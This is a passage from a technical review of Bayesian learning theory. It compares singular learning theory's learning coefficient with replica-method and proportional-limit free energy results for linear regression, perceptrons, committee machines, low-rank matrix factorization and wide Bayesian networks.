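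IIC = log[R(w⁺) − R(w_φ)] + (1/n) log det AAᵀ + (1/n) log κ − log n,

where w⁺ is now the exact fit with the highest prior density, w_φ is the prior's peak, and κ compares the prior's curvature along the set of exact fits with its curvature at the peak. This version uses a Laplace approximation for a prior concentrated near its peak, and it requires A to have full rank on the set of exact fits. The network y = abx with a single data point labelled zero violates this condition, because A vanishes where the two lines of exact fits cross.

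When A has full rank, the training loss near an exact fit is a sum of n squares in n independent directions. For fixed data, its learning coefficient is therefore n/2, however large d is. Watanabe's λ is the learning coefficient of the expected loss, which can be much larger, as in the Gaussian example.

### How well the criterion tracks test error

Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the IIC on samples of 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, using random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random projections of the input). With d features and n data points, BIC for d < n and the IIC for d > n together reproduced double descent, except close to d = n. In double descent, test error peaks near d = n and then falls again as d grows.

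In *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, Hu and Hodgkinson (2026) varied the number of random Fourier features on eight data sets. For fits with the smallest sum of squared weights, the rank correlation between the IIC and test error was 0.80 on facial temperature measurements, 0.98 on one set of digits and 1.00 on the other six. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because if test error falls steadily as features are added, any score that also falls steadily has a rank correlation of one with it. In a more demanding test with polynomial features, which performed poorly, the IIC no longer fell steadily and roughly followed the test error.

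Labels that are pure noise with unit variance show why the criterion can favour larger models. For Gaussian features and large n, the formula gives

IIC ≈ −1 − (d/n) log(1 − n/d).

For n = 1,000, this is 0.386 with 2,000 features and 0.054 with 10,000. The difference in free energy is 166 nats in favour of the larger model, even though no feature is relevant. Test error also falls, from 2.0 to 1.11, but predicting zero everywhere would give 1.0. As the number of features grows, XXᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity, so the dual prior gets closer to treating the labels as independent noise, which they are here.

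Hu and Hodgkinson also extend the criterion to other penalties. For a penalty on the sum of |w_i|^p with p > 2, a best prior scale exists only if d is at most np/(p − 2), which is 3n when p = 3. In their experiments with p = 1, which favours sparse weights, both the norm term and the sharpness term fell as d grew.

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, connect the IIC to test error through PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average test loss of a posterior by its training loss and its divergence from the prior. For one output per data point, their theorem states that, as the noise variance goes to zero and then n goes to infinity, the posterior's average squared test error is at most

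½ (1 + log 2π + IIC + P),

apart from vanishing terms. P measures how much the training loss at the prior's peak varies between data sets.

A direct calculation suggests that this bound fails when d is proportional to n. With n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and pure-noise labels of variance 4, the bound is about 5, but the actual average error is 8.4. Of that error, 4 comes from the noise in the test labels, 0.4 from w⁺, and 4 from the posterior's spread over the 9,000 directions that the data do not constrain. The term P uses only the loss at the prior's peak, as if the prior were concentrated there. In this example the prior variance of each weight is small, but the variances of 10,000 weights add up to a large variance in the output.

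### Evidence slopes in singular linear models

Rao used the exact evidence to test the learning coefficient λ in linear models with redundant weights. The features are linear combinations of only r underlying variables, so d − r directions in weight space have no effect on the predictions, and λ = r/2. BIC's error in the log evidence should therefore have a slope of −(d − r)/2 against log n.

With d = 6 and sample sizes from 50 upwards, the measured slope was −2.50 at rank 1, −1.49 at rank 3 and 0.07 at rank 6, close to the predicted −2.5, −1.5 and 0. Replacing d/2 with r/2 brought the slope to between 0.01 and 0.07 at every rank. (The proposition in the paper has the opposite sign to these measurements, and the printed formula for estimating λ from the slope contains an extra factor of ½.)

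A second experiment compared two linear descriptions of the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. The exact log evidences were −297.53 and −297.76. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75. The version with r/2 gave −293.80 for both, which removed the spurious difference but was still about 4 nats too high. Rao's claim that such descriptions always have nearly equal evidence is too general, because two matrices D with the same column span can have different products DDᵀ. The two descriptions then assign different covariances to the data, and the gap in log evidence can grow in proportion to n.

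These experiments keep d far below n, but the exact formula extends the result to d > n. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 1,000 data points, the features combine only r independent Gaussian variables, the prior is wide and the true function is zero. Then XXᵀ has r nonzero eigenvalues, and

λ(n) ≈ −(n/2) log(1 − r/n).

For r = 10 this is 5.03, within 1% of λ = 5, even with ten times as many weights as data points. For r = 500 it is 347, compared with λ = 250. In these linear models, the accuracy of λ depends on how n compares with the rank r, not on the number of redundant weights.

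## What does the replica method give in place of the logarithmic term?

The replica method gives a free energy proportional to D, with a coefficient that depends on n/D and comes from optimising a function of two numbers. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the evidence contains a determinant, and random-matrix theory gives its limit when n and D grow together. Most other likelihoods have no such formula, so the replica method is used instead. Physicists invented it to average free energies in disordered magnets and have applied it to learning since the 1980s.

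### Teacher and student

A teacher draws D weights w*_i independently from a prior P_0 with mean square one. Each input x has D independent entries with mean zero and variance one. Its label y comes from a distribution P_out(y|z), where z = x·w*/√D. This is a generalized linear model. A Gaussian P_out centred at z gives linear regression, and setting y to the sign of z gives the noiseless perceptron. The student is given n labelled inputs, P_0 and P_out, and computes the posterior over the weights. The model has d = D parameters, and n and D go to infinity with α = n/D fixed.

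The factor 1/√D keeps z of order one, so each label typically adds a bounded amount to the free energy. With n = αD labels, the free energy is then of order D. Replacing one data point changes it by a bounded amount, so its fluctuations between data sets are only of order √D. These fluctuations vanish relative to D as D grows. Nearly every data set therefore has the same free energy density, and we only need to calculate the average.

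### Copies of the posterior

The average of log Z over data sets is hard to compute because the logarithm stands between the average and the integral over weights. Averages of Z^k for whole numbers k are easier, and the two are related by

E[log Z] = lim (1/k) log E[Zᵏ]  as k → 0.

For a whole number k, Zᵏ is an integral over k copies of the student, called replicas, which all see the same data. The teacher acts as one more copy. For Gaussian inputs, the values z_a = x·w_a/√D for the different copies are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

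Q_ab = w_a·w_b/D.

The average over one data point therefore depends on the weights only through Q. Since the data points are independent, n of them contribute exp(αD g(Q)) for some function g. The prior probability of a given overlap matrix also has the form exp(D s(Q)). An integral over kD weights has become an integral over a few overlaps:

E[Zᵏ] = ∫ exp(D[α g(Q) + s(Q)]) dQ.

For large D, the largest value of the exponent dominates the integral. This is a saddle-point calculation like Laplace's method, but the number of variables no longer grows with D, so it avoids the problems Laplace's method has in high dimensions.

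To find the maximum, physicists usually assume replica symmetry, meaning that all pairs of different copies have the same overlap q. This makes the exponent an explicit function of k, and they then let k go to zero. The calculation is not a proof, because they extend a formula from whole-number k to k near zero, exchange the limits in k and D, and guess the form of Q.

### Why the symmetric guess is right here

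Given the data, the teacher's weights have the same distribution as a draw from the posterior, because the student's prior and likelihood are the ones that generated the weights and the data. The overlap between the teacher and a posterior sample therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between two posterior samples. Physicists call this a Nishimori identity. It holds at every n and D, so one number q can describe both kinds of overlap.

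Replica symmetry also requires that the overlap hardly varies from one draw to the next. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proves this after giving the student a very weak noisy reading of every weight. Roughly speaking, the average overlap changes with the strength of these readings at a rate of D times the overlap's variance. The average overlap is bounded, so it can't change quickly over a whole range of strengths, and when D is large the variance must therefore be small at most of them. The readings are too weak to change the limiting free energy density.

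If the student uses the wrong prior or noise level, the identity fails and the theorem based on it no longer applies. The overlaps may then have a more complicated structure, known as replica symmetry breaking.

### The formula for generalized linear models

Barbier and colleagues proved that

F_n/D → min over q in [0, 1] of max over r ≥ 0 of [rq/2 − ψ(r) − αΨ(q)].

The functions ψ and Ψ are expected log evidences of two problems with a single unknown number.

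- In the first problem, the student observes √r w_0 + Z, where w_0 comes from P_0 and Z is standard Gaussian noise. Then ψ(r) = E log ∫ exp(r w w_0 + √r w Z − r w²/2) dP_0(w), which is the expected log evidence relative to pure noise.
- In the second, the student knows a standard Gaussian V and sees a label y drawn from P_out(y|√q V + √(1−q) U), with U an unknown standard Gaussian. Then Ψ(q) = E log E_u P_out(y|√q V + √(1−q) u), where the inner average is over a standard Gaussian u.

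The solution (q, r) satisfies q = 2ψ′(r) and r = 2αΨ′(q). The first equation gives the overlap q when each weight has its own noisy observation of strength r. The second gives the strength r at which such observations are equivalent to the n labels when the overlap is q. The optimal q is unique for almost every α, and when it is, the student's expected log loss on a new label tends to −Ψ(q).

The best parameter is the teacher's own, so subtracting its loss gives

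expected excess/D → min over q of max over r of [α(Ψ(1) − Ψ(q)) + rq/2 − ψ(r)].

This is the mutual information between the labels and the weights, per weight. Differentiating with respect to log α gives the effective learning coefficient,

λ(n)/D → α(Ψ(1) − Ψ(q)).

For linear regression with unit noise variance and a Gaussian prior, the two equations reduce to the last section's equation for the output's posterior variance, v = 1 − q. With 1,000 data points and 10,000 features, the expected excess is 340 nats. The earlier figure of 96.6 nats assumed a true function of zero. The effective coefficient λ(n)/D is 0.03 at α = 0.1, 0.24 at α = 1, 0.47 at α = 10 and 0.497 at α = 100. Mozeika and colleagues recovered earlier replica results for maximum likelihood regression with an exact calculation that doesn't use replicas.

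The proof connects the original problem to a solvable one through a parameter t that runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the student has the original labels. As t grows, a Gaussian variable that the student partly knows gradually replaces the term x·w*/√D in each label. The student also receives a noisy observation of each weight, which becomes more accurate as t grows. At t = 1, the weights are no longer coupled, and the free energy is a sum over D copies of the first scalar problem and n copies of the second.

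The derivative with respect to t produces the term rq/2 and a remainder, which contains the difference between the overlap and a freely chosen function q(t). If q(t) equals the average overlap at every t, the remainder vanishes in the limit, because the overlap hardly varies. Two different choices of r(t) then give a lower and an upper bound on the free energy density, and these bounds agree.

This adaptive interpolation method needs only mild conditions. The prior must have a finite third moment, the labels must have a finite moment of order slightly above two, and continuous labels must contain a little Gaussian noise. The input entries must be independent but need not be Gaussian. *Bayes optimal learning in high-dimensional linear regression with network side information* (Nandy and Sen, 2024) uses the method for regression where a graph also indicates which features are likely to matter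 together. Its limit allows D > n but requires each weight to take finitely many values.

### Many data points per weight

To compare the formula with the fixed-dimension one, let α go to infinity after n and D. Suppose first that P_0 has a density and that the label depends smoothly on z. Let I be the Fisher information of one label about its z, averaged over inputs, so that Gaussian noise of variance Δ gives I = 1/Δ. For large α, q approaches 1 and r approaches αI. Together, the labels determine each weight about as well as a single direct reading with variance 1/(αI). For a Gaussian prior this gives

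expected excess ≈ (D/2) log(I n/D).

The coefficient D/2 is the regular learning coefficient, but the logarithm is of n/D instead of n. The fixed-dimension formula gives the same result if one keeps its constant terms, because the term ½ log det J, which BIC drops, turns log n into log(n/D), as in the earlier example with many groups. At n = 10D and I = 1, the excess is about 1.15D nats, while BIC's penalty for D = 10,000 is 5.8D.

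So the proportional limit and the fixed-dimension limit agree in this class of models once there are many data points per weight. They also agree under sparse priors. If a fraction p of the weights have Gaussian values and the rest are exactly zero, the coefficient becomes pD/2, which is the learning coefficient of a regular model containing only the nonzero weights.

The noiseless sign perceptron has twice the coefficient. With Gaussian weights, the formula gives

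expected excess ≈ D log(n/D) + 0.17D.

Watanabe's theorem does not cover this model, because a weight vector that gets one label wrong has likelihood zero and therefore infinite loss. But the volume argument still explains the factor of two. Two weight vectors at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs, which grows like the distance between them, while the excess loss of a regular model grows like the distance squared. Only the D − 1 coordinates of the direction matter, so the prior probability of disagreeing with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of inputs is of order ε^(D−1), instead of the ε^((D−1)/2) that quadratic growth would give.

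In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Shun-ichi Amari obtained the same coefficient for fixed D. He proved that for noiseless binary classifiers of any architecture, the average predictive log loss after n examples is about d/n. Multiplying by n gives λ(n) → d, and d = D for the perceptron.

Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, had earlier derived the possible rates at which the classification error falls, using the annealed approximation, which replaces the average of log Z by the logarithm of the average of Z. The error falls like 1/n for a noiseless deterministic machine with a unique correct parameter, such as the sign perceptron. For a machine with random outputs, it falls like 1/n toward a positive constant, which matches the smooth case. If the correct parameters have positive prior probability, it falls like 1/n², and the excess free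 energy stays bounded, so λ is zero. For a deterministic machine with noisy labels, it falls like 1/√n. Such a machine cannot represent the noise, so the student's likelihood is wrong and the formula above does not apply.

The annealed approximation gives the right coefficient for the sign perceptron but the wrong constants. It predicts an excess of D log(n/D) − 0.14D and an error of D/n for a single draw from the posterior. The replica formula gives 0.625D/n for that error and 0.442D/n for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which takes a majority vote over the posterior.

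The ratio of these two errors is √2, because when the overlap q is near 1, the angle between the teacher and a posterior sample is √2 times the angle between the teacher and the posterior mean. Opper and Haussler, also using statistical mechanics, found the same ratio for a perceptron with noisy labels in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991).

### Jumps and hard phases

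At moderate α, λ(n)/D can change abruptly, with one general restriction. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) shows that, for noiseless labels and random inputs, the expected information gained from each new label never increases with n. This gain is λ(n)/n, so λ(n) can grow at most in proportion to n, but it can still drop suddenly.

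λ(n) drops suddenly in the binary perceptron, whose weights are all +1 or −1. When n/D passes 1.249, the overlap jumps to 1 and the posterior concentrates on the teacher, up to a vanishing fraction of the weights. Just before the jump, the Bayes-optimal classifier mislabels about 19% of new inputs, and the formula gives λ(n) ≈ 0.49D. Just after it, λ(n)/D is zero, and the excess free energy stays at D log 2, the full information in D binary weights. Fixed-dimension theory correctly gives λ = 0 for any finite set of parameters, but it includes the entire D log 2 in the bounded remainder and does not predict where the jump occurs.

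The jump arises because the function to be optimised has two competing solutions. Approximate message passing (AMP), an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of every weight, follows the equations q = 2ψ′(r) and r = 2αΨ′(q) step by step from a small starting overlap. It stops at the first solution it reaches, even if the other one is optimal. In the binary perceptron, AMP finds the teacher's weights only when n/D is above 1.493, although the data determine them once n/D exceeds 1.249. Barbier and colleagues call such an interval a hard phase and conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better there, but nobody has proved this.

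| Label | Weights | n/D at which the data determine the teacher | n/D at which AMP finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(z) | ±1 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| sign(\|z\| − 0.6745) | ±1 | 1 | 1.566 |
| \|z\| | Gaussian | 1 | 1.128 |

The formula behind this table is a theorem, but Barbier and colleagues computed the thresholds numerically, without rigorous error bounds. In the second row, the number 0.6745 makes both labels equally likely. Up to n = D the overlap is zero, and the student can predict each new label no better than a fair coin toss. The excess is therefore n log 2, so λ(n) also equals n log 2 until it falls to zero at n = D. By contrast, a sign perceptron with Gaussian or sparse Gaussian weights has no jump, and AMP is optimal for it at every α.

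### Committee machines of fixed width

A committee machine is a network with one hidden layer of H sign neurons, and it outputs the sign of their sum. It learns only the HD first-layer weights. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) extended the formula to such networks, with H fixed while n and D grow. The numbers q and r become H × H matrices, because each hidden neuron of the student can overlap with each hidden neuron of the teacher. The proof depends on an unproven assumption about the sign of a sum of derivatives, so the formula is still conditional for H ≥ 2.

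For H = 2 with Gaussian weights, the solution changes at n/D ≈ 2.04. Below this value, all entries of q are equal, and the student's estimates of the two weight vectors are identical. Above it, each hidden neuron overlaps more with one particular neuron of the teacher, and the error starts to fall quickly. Physicists call this specialization. It does not occur if the hidden neurons are linear. The change is continuous with Gaussian weights, but with two neurons and ±1 weights the student can jump to perfect prediction at n/D ≈ 1.54, although AMP needs n/D = 1.99 to reach it.

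For large H, with the limit in H taken after the limit in D, the transition is discontinuous and happens at n of order HD. The error, which Aubin and colleagues measure as half the mean squared error for labels of ±1, first approaches a plateau at about 0.28. By then the student has learned the sum of the teacher's weight vectors but cannot tell the vectors apart. The optimal error drops at n ≈ 7.65HD and then falls as 1.25HD/n. AMP stays on the plateau unless n is at least of order H²D.

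On the plateau, a direct calculation gives a log loss of 0.43 nats per new label, so λ(n) grows in proportion to n, as about 0.43n, and reaches 3.3HD just before the transition. By Amari's theorem, its limit is about HD. A learning coefficient measured on the plateau would therefore be up to three times too large.

Aubin and colleagues leave open the case where H grows in proportion to D, which a later section covers. They also assume that the student has the same number of hidden neurons as the teacher. A teacher drawn from a Gaussian prior almost surely has weight vectors that are all different, so none of its neurons are redundant.

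Singular learning theory mainly concerns the opposite case, in which the student has more neurons than it needs. Aubin and colleagues say the replica method can handle this case, but their proof does not easily extend to it. A smaller teacher is not a typical draw from the student's prior, so the Nishimori identity no longer guarantees replica symmetry.

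## What do the two theories say about low-rank matrix factorization?

A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by two weight matrices, so fitting it means factorizing a matrix. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, and Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated its exact learning coefficient in 2005. Mathematicians have also proved a free energy formula in the proportional limit for a closely related model, a low-rank matrix observed with noise. With both results, we can check whether the two limits agree.

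### Why a matrix product is singular

Let the network be y = BAx + noise, with D inputs, H hidden neurons and N outputs. The matrix A is H × D and B is N × H, so the network has d = H(D + N) parameters. For any invertible H × H matrix G, replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged. If the true matrix has rank r = H, there is no other redundancy. The optimal set is a smooth surface of dimension H² and the loss grows quadratically in all other directions, so λ = (d − H²)/2.

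If r is below H, there are more ways to produce the true matrix. As Drton and Plummer point out, the derivative of the product with respect to the weights also loses rank at such points. In the extreme case the true matrix is zero, and the optimal set is the set of all pairs with BA = 0. It consists of several pieces, one for each possible rank k of B. On the piece with rank k, the columns of A must lie in the null space of B, and counting dimensions shows that the loss grows in

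HN − k(N + H − D − k)

directions. The LLC at a typical point of the piece is half this number. For D = N = H = 100, the number is smallest at k = 50, where it equals 7,500. This gives λ ≤ 3,750, compared with d/2 = 10,000. Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem shows that the points where pieces meet do not lower λ any further. (Kurumadani's general upper bound for three-layer networks gives 5,000 here, so it is not always exact.)

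### The exact learning coefficient

Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list λ and its multiplicity m for every case:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| D + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Dr)/2 | 1 |
| N + r > D + H | (HD − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| H + r > D + N | DN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, D + N + H + r even | DN/2 − (D + N − H − r)²/8 | 1 |
| None of these, D + N + H + r odd | DN/2 − (D + N − H − r)²/8 + 1/8 | 2 |

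When the true matrix is zero, the piece-counting argument reproduces the whole table. The extra 1/8 and the multiplicity of 2 appear when two neighbouring values of k tie for the minimum.

The next table is for 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a true matrix of rank 10. Its third column gives half the dimension of the set of matrices with rank at most H, which is the penalty BIC users normally choose for this model.

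| Hidden neurons H | d/2 | Half the dimension of the matrix set | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Beyond H = 190, adding hidden neurons no longer changes λ, because 10,000 numbers already describe any 100 × 100 matrix.

Liu and Suzuki also estimated λ from posterior samples for a small network with D = 3, N = 4 and H = r = 3. Their estimate was 6.33, while the exact value is 6 and d/2 is 10.5. Their estimator's error shrinks only like 1/√log n.

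### Letting the matrices grow

For D = N and H + r ≤ 2D, the formula becomes, apart from the 1/8,

λ = D²/2 − (2D − H − r)²/8.

If H and r grow in proportion to D, λ and d both grow like D². The ratio of λ to d/2 therefore tends to a constant, which is 3/8 for a square network with a zero true matrix. If H and r stay fixed while D grows, λ is close to D(H + r)/2. Each hidden neuron needed to represent the true matrix then adds about D to λ, and each redundant one adds about D/2.

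### A rank-one matrix in noise

In the spiked matrix model, one observes

Y = √(s/D) UVᵀ + Z,

where U has D random entries, V has N, and Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian noise. The number s is the signal strength. Suppose that one reads every entry of UVᵀ/√D n times with noise variance σ². The average of these readings contains all the information about U and V, and it is equivalent to a single matrix Y with s = n/σ². Reduced-rank regression with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance is nearly the same model, because n data points measure each entry of BA about n times.

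In the fixed-dimension limit, D and N stay fixed while s goes to infinity with n. In the proportional limit, s stays fixed while D and N go to infinity.

The free energy is simplest in the symmetric case, where V = U and one observes only the entries above the diagonal. For entries of U with mean square one, the formula is

expected excess/D → min over q ≥ 0 of [s(1 + q²)/4 − ψ(sq)].

Here ψ is the expected log evidence for one weight seen through Gaussian noise, as in the last section, and the best q is the overlap between U and a posterior sample, up to sign. Physicists had found the formula with the replica method. *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (2016) proved it for discrete priors, provided that the function of q has at most three stationary points. In *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation*, Lelarge and Miolane (2016) removed this condition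 and allowed any prior with a finite second moment. In *Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation*, Miolane (2017) proved the corresponding formula for two different factors U and V.

For a standard Gaussian prior, ψ(γ) = γ/2 − ½ log(1 + γ), and Lelarge and Miolane solve for the overlap:

q = 0 if s ≤ 1,  q = 1 − 1/s if s > 1.

Below s = 1, the posterior therefore learns nothing about U to leading order, and the best estimate of every entry of the matrix is zero. With two different Gaussian factors the threshold is s = √(D/N), which is again 1 for a square matrix. Substituting the solution into Miolane's formula for a square matrix gives

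expected excess/D → s/2 if s ≤ 1,  log s + 1/(2s) if s > 1.

Below the threshold, the excess equals the entire expected gain in log-likelihood from using the true matrix instead of a zero matrix. To leading order, the model then predicts the data no better than a model that treats the data as pure noise.

### Where λ log n appears

For a fixed noise variance, s is proportional to n, so differentiating with respect to log s gives the effective learning coefficient. For a square matrix, λ(n)/D tends to s/2 below the threshold and to 1 − 1/(2s) above it. As s grows, λ(n) approaches D. The fixed-dimension theory gives D − ½ for H = r = 1, so the two theories agree to leading order.

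This test is a mild one, because a true matrix that comes from the prior has rank one and the model contains no redundant neuron. For a zero true matrix, the replica formula no longer applies, but one can integrate over V exactly. The remaining integral over U depends only on the singular values of the noise matrix, whose limits are known. The result is

excess/D → 0 if s ≤ 1,  ½(log s − 3 + 4/√s − 1/s) if s > 1,

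and above the threshold λ(n)/D tends to ½(1 − 1/√s)². For large s this approaches ½, and the fixed-dimension value for H = 1 and r = 0 is exactly D/2. The theories therefore agree for a redundant neuron as well. The table evaluates both limiting formulas for D = N = 1,000 and a noise variance of 100, so that the threshold is at n = 100.

| n | s | λ(n), true rank 1 | λ(n), true rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
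| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 950 | 234 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 995 | 405 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 490 |
| Fixed-dimension λ | | 999.5 | 500 |

λ(n) converges much more slowly when the neuron is redundant. In that case the posterior partly aligns U and V with the strongest directions of the noise, and the effect fades only like 1/√s.

As in earlier examples, λ log n can be far from the free energy. At n = 10,000 and true rank 1, λ log n is 9,206 nats but the excess is 4,610 nats, because the excess contains log(n/100) instead of log n. Below the threshold, the excess has no logarithmic term and grows in proportion to n.

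Lelarge and Miolane call fixed s a high-noise regime because the estimation error stays positive however large D becomes. If instead the entries of UVᵀ are of order one and the noise variance is one, a single reading already gives s = D, far above the threshold.

### Optimal and efficient estimation

Evaluating the posterior exactly can take exponential time, so a practical method may have a larger error than the formula gives. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates U from the leading eigenvector of Y. In the symmetric model, the largest eigenvalue of Y divided by √D converges to 2 for s ≤ 1, the same value as for pure noise, and to √s + 1/√s for s > 1. For s > 1, the squared correlation between the eigenvector and U is 1 − 1/s. Lelarge and Miolane show that, under a Gaussian prior, PCA attains the smallest possible error at every s.

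With a sparse prior, the optimal method can succeed where PCA fails. Suppose 99% of the entries of U are zero and the others are +10 or −10 with equal probability, which gives a mean square of one. As long as the posterior estimates U no better than the prior does, the excess is s/4 per entry. But the excess equals the information in the data about U, which cannot exceed the entropy of U, 0.063 nats per entry. The posterior must therefore start to improve on the prior before s reaches 0.252.

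PCA still needs s > 1. AMP from an uninformative start does too, because its updates increase a small overlap only if s > 1 when the priors have mean zero and variance one.

According to Miolane, Deshpande and Montanari showed that when entries equal one with probability ε and zero otherwise, AMP is optimal for ε above a critical value. Lesieur and colleagues conjectured that a hard phase can exist below this value, as in the binary perceptron. The theorems of Miolane and of Lelarge and Miolane give the optimal error even in such a phase.

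### Ranks that grow with the matrix

Both works extend their formulas to any fixed rank H. As in the committee machine, the overlap is then an H × H matrix, while the exponent in the replica calculation is of order HD. If H grows in proportion to D, the number of entries in this matrix is of the same order as the exponent, so evaluating the integral at a single best overlap matrix is no longer justified.

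Simple bounds still hold at every size. Take a D × D matrix BA/√H with standard Gaussian factors, and let t = n/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio per entry. If one knew A, finding B would be D separate linear regressions, and their total expected excess would be

X = (D/2) E log det(I + tAAᵀ/H).

If B were known and only A unknown, the information in the data would also be X. When both are unknown, it is at least X and, by the chain rule for information, at most 2X. The excess over X is also at most (D²/2) log(1 + t), because a Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given variance.

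For D = 1,000, H = 100 and t = 1, the excess must lie between about 118,000 and 236,000 nats, which is the same order as the number of parameters, 200,000. At these dimensions, the slope of the excess reaches the fixed-dimension λ of 95,000 as t goes to infinity.

When H is much larger than D, AᵀA/H approaches the identity matrix, and the lower bound X approaches (D²/2) log(1 + t), which equals the upper bound. The model then behaves like one with D² independent Gaussian coefficients, and the number of weights, 2DH, no longer matters. The slope for large t is D²/2, which matches the table of exact coefficients. When H is proportional to D, the bounds determine the order of the excess but not its exact value.

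### Singular values without a gap

In the examples so far, the true matrix has an exact rank. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory) that this is unrealistic for trained networks. He considers factoring a network's weight matrix into two smaller ones, as engineers do when they compress or fine-tune a model. The free energy then depends on the matrix's singular values. A formula with a low-rank λ applies only if some of them are zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. According to Vaintrob, most singular values of real weight matrices instead follow a power law, σ_i ≈ i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

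Vaintrob states that, for every n, the singular values below a cutoff cannot all be treated as zero, because they are not negligible and the values above the cutoff are not clearly separated from them. He leaves out the mathematics.

The rank-one results allow a test when H is much smaller than D, because the components then contribute almost independently. With unit noise variance, component i has signal strength nσ_i²/D, so it becomes detectable once n exceeds D/σ_i². This threshold is D times Vaintrob's, because the noise in a D × D matrix also has large singular values. With D = 10,000, H = 100 and α = 0.4, the 17th component crosses its threshold at n ≈ 96,500 and the 18th at n ≈ 101,000, so a cutoff at 17 could be accurate only in this narrow range of n.

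The next table assumes a prior under which each component typically has its actual size.

| n | Components that have reached the threshold | λ(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 4,070 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 40,700 |
| 100,000 | 17 | 308,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 888,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 989,000 |

λ(n) rises without levelling off until the data have revealed all 100 components, and then it approaches the full-rank value of 995,000. At n = 100,000, a cutoff at rank 17 gives λ = 170,000 for a network with 17 hidden neurons and 583,000 for one with 100. Neither is close to 308,000.

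The result is very different when there is a gap in the singular values. If 17 singular values equal 1 and the other 83 equal 0.001, λ(n) stays within 5% of 170,000 from n = 100,000 to n = 100,000,000.

The calculation supports Vaintrob's claim under this prior, but the size of the failure depends on the prior. If the prior instead makes it likely that all 100 components are far above the threshold, each component that the data have not yet revealed contributes between D/2 and D to λ(n), and each revealed one contributes about D. In that case λ(n) stays between about 500,000 and 1,000,000, so a constant λ would be right to within a factor of two.

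It is less certain how far this argument applies to whole networks. Vaintrob freezes all the other layers and assumes that the loss depends only on how well the product approximates the original weight matrix, a step he calls "sketchy". He also acknowledges that the singular values outside the power law might matter most.

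## What is the posterior of a Bayesian network whose width grows with the data?

If a Bayesian network becomes infinitely wide while the data set stays fixed, it turns into a Gaussian process, a model whose outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If the width grows in proportion to the data, the posterior can also adjust the variance of this Gaussian process. Linear networks have exact formulas, which we can compare with the learning coefficient.

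The basic example is a network with one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = (1/√H) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x/√D), summed over the H hidden neurons,

where φ is the activation function and every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The labels are y = f(x) + Gaussian noise of variance σ².

### Infinite width and a fixed data set

Under the prior, each output is a sum of H independent terms of order 1/√H. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at the n training inputs become jointly Gaussian as H goes to infinity. Their covariance matrix C, the kernel, has entries

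C_ij = average over w of φ(w·x_i/√D) φ(w·x_j/√D).

*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) traces this limit to Radford Neal's 1996 work. The labels do not affect C, so the features stay random and the network is in the kernel regime. Its free energy is the one given earlier for linear regression, with C in place of τ²XXᵀ, and it is finite even though the network has infinitely many weights. If φ is linear, C is XXᵀ/D, and the network is exactly that regression model with prior variance 1/D.

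The approximation requires H to be much larger than n. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that realistic networks are typically not that wide. In the proportional limit, n, D and H go to infinity with fixed ratios. The network has d = H(D + 1) weights, so d grows like n² and the amount of data per weight still goes to zero. With n = H = 1,000 and D = 2,000, there are about 2,000 weights for each data point. (Letting n grow as fast as the number of weights is a different limit, which the next section covers.)

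### One hidden layer of linear neurons

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved the linear case in the proportional limit by integrating out one layer of weights at a time, starting with the readout weights a_i.

For fixed hidden weights W, the output is linear in the a_i. The labels are then Gaussian with covariance σ²I + C(W), where

C(W) = XWᵀWXᵀ/(HD).

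This random kernel, C(W), measures how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of training inputs. Each entry is within about 1/√H of the corresponding entry of C. But C(W) has rank at most H, so when n is comparable to H, the matrix as a whole is very different from C.

The next step is to average the Gaussian density of y over W. Write the density as a Fourier integral over an auxiliary vector p with n entries. W then appears only in exp(−½ pᵀC(W)p). The exponent contains a sum of H independent squared Gaussians, each with variance pᵀCp/H, so the average is

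(1 + pᵀCp/H)^(−H/2).

This is also the average of exp(−½ u pᵀCp) if u is the mean of H squared standard Gaussians. Undoing the Fourier integral gives

Z_n = average over u of the density of N(0, σ²I + uC) at y.

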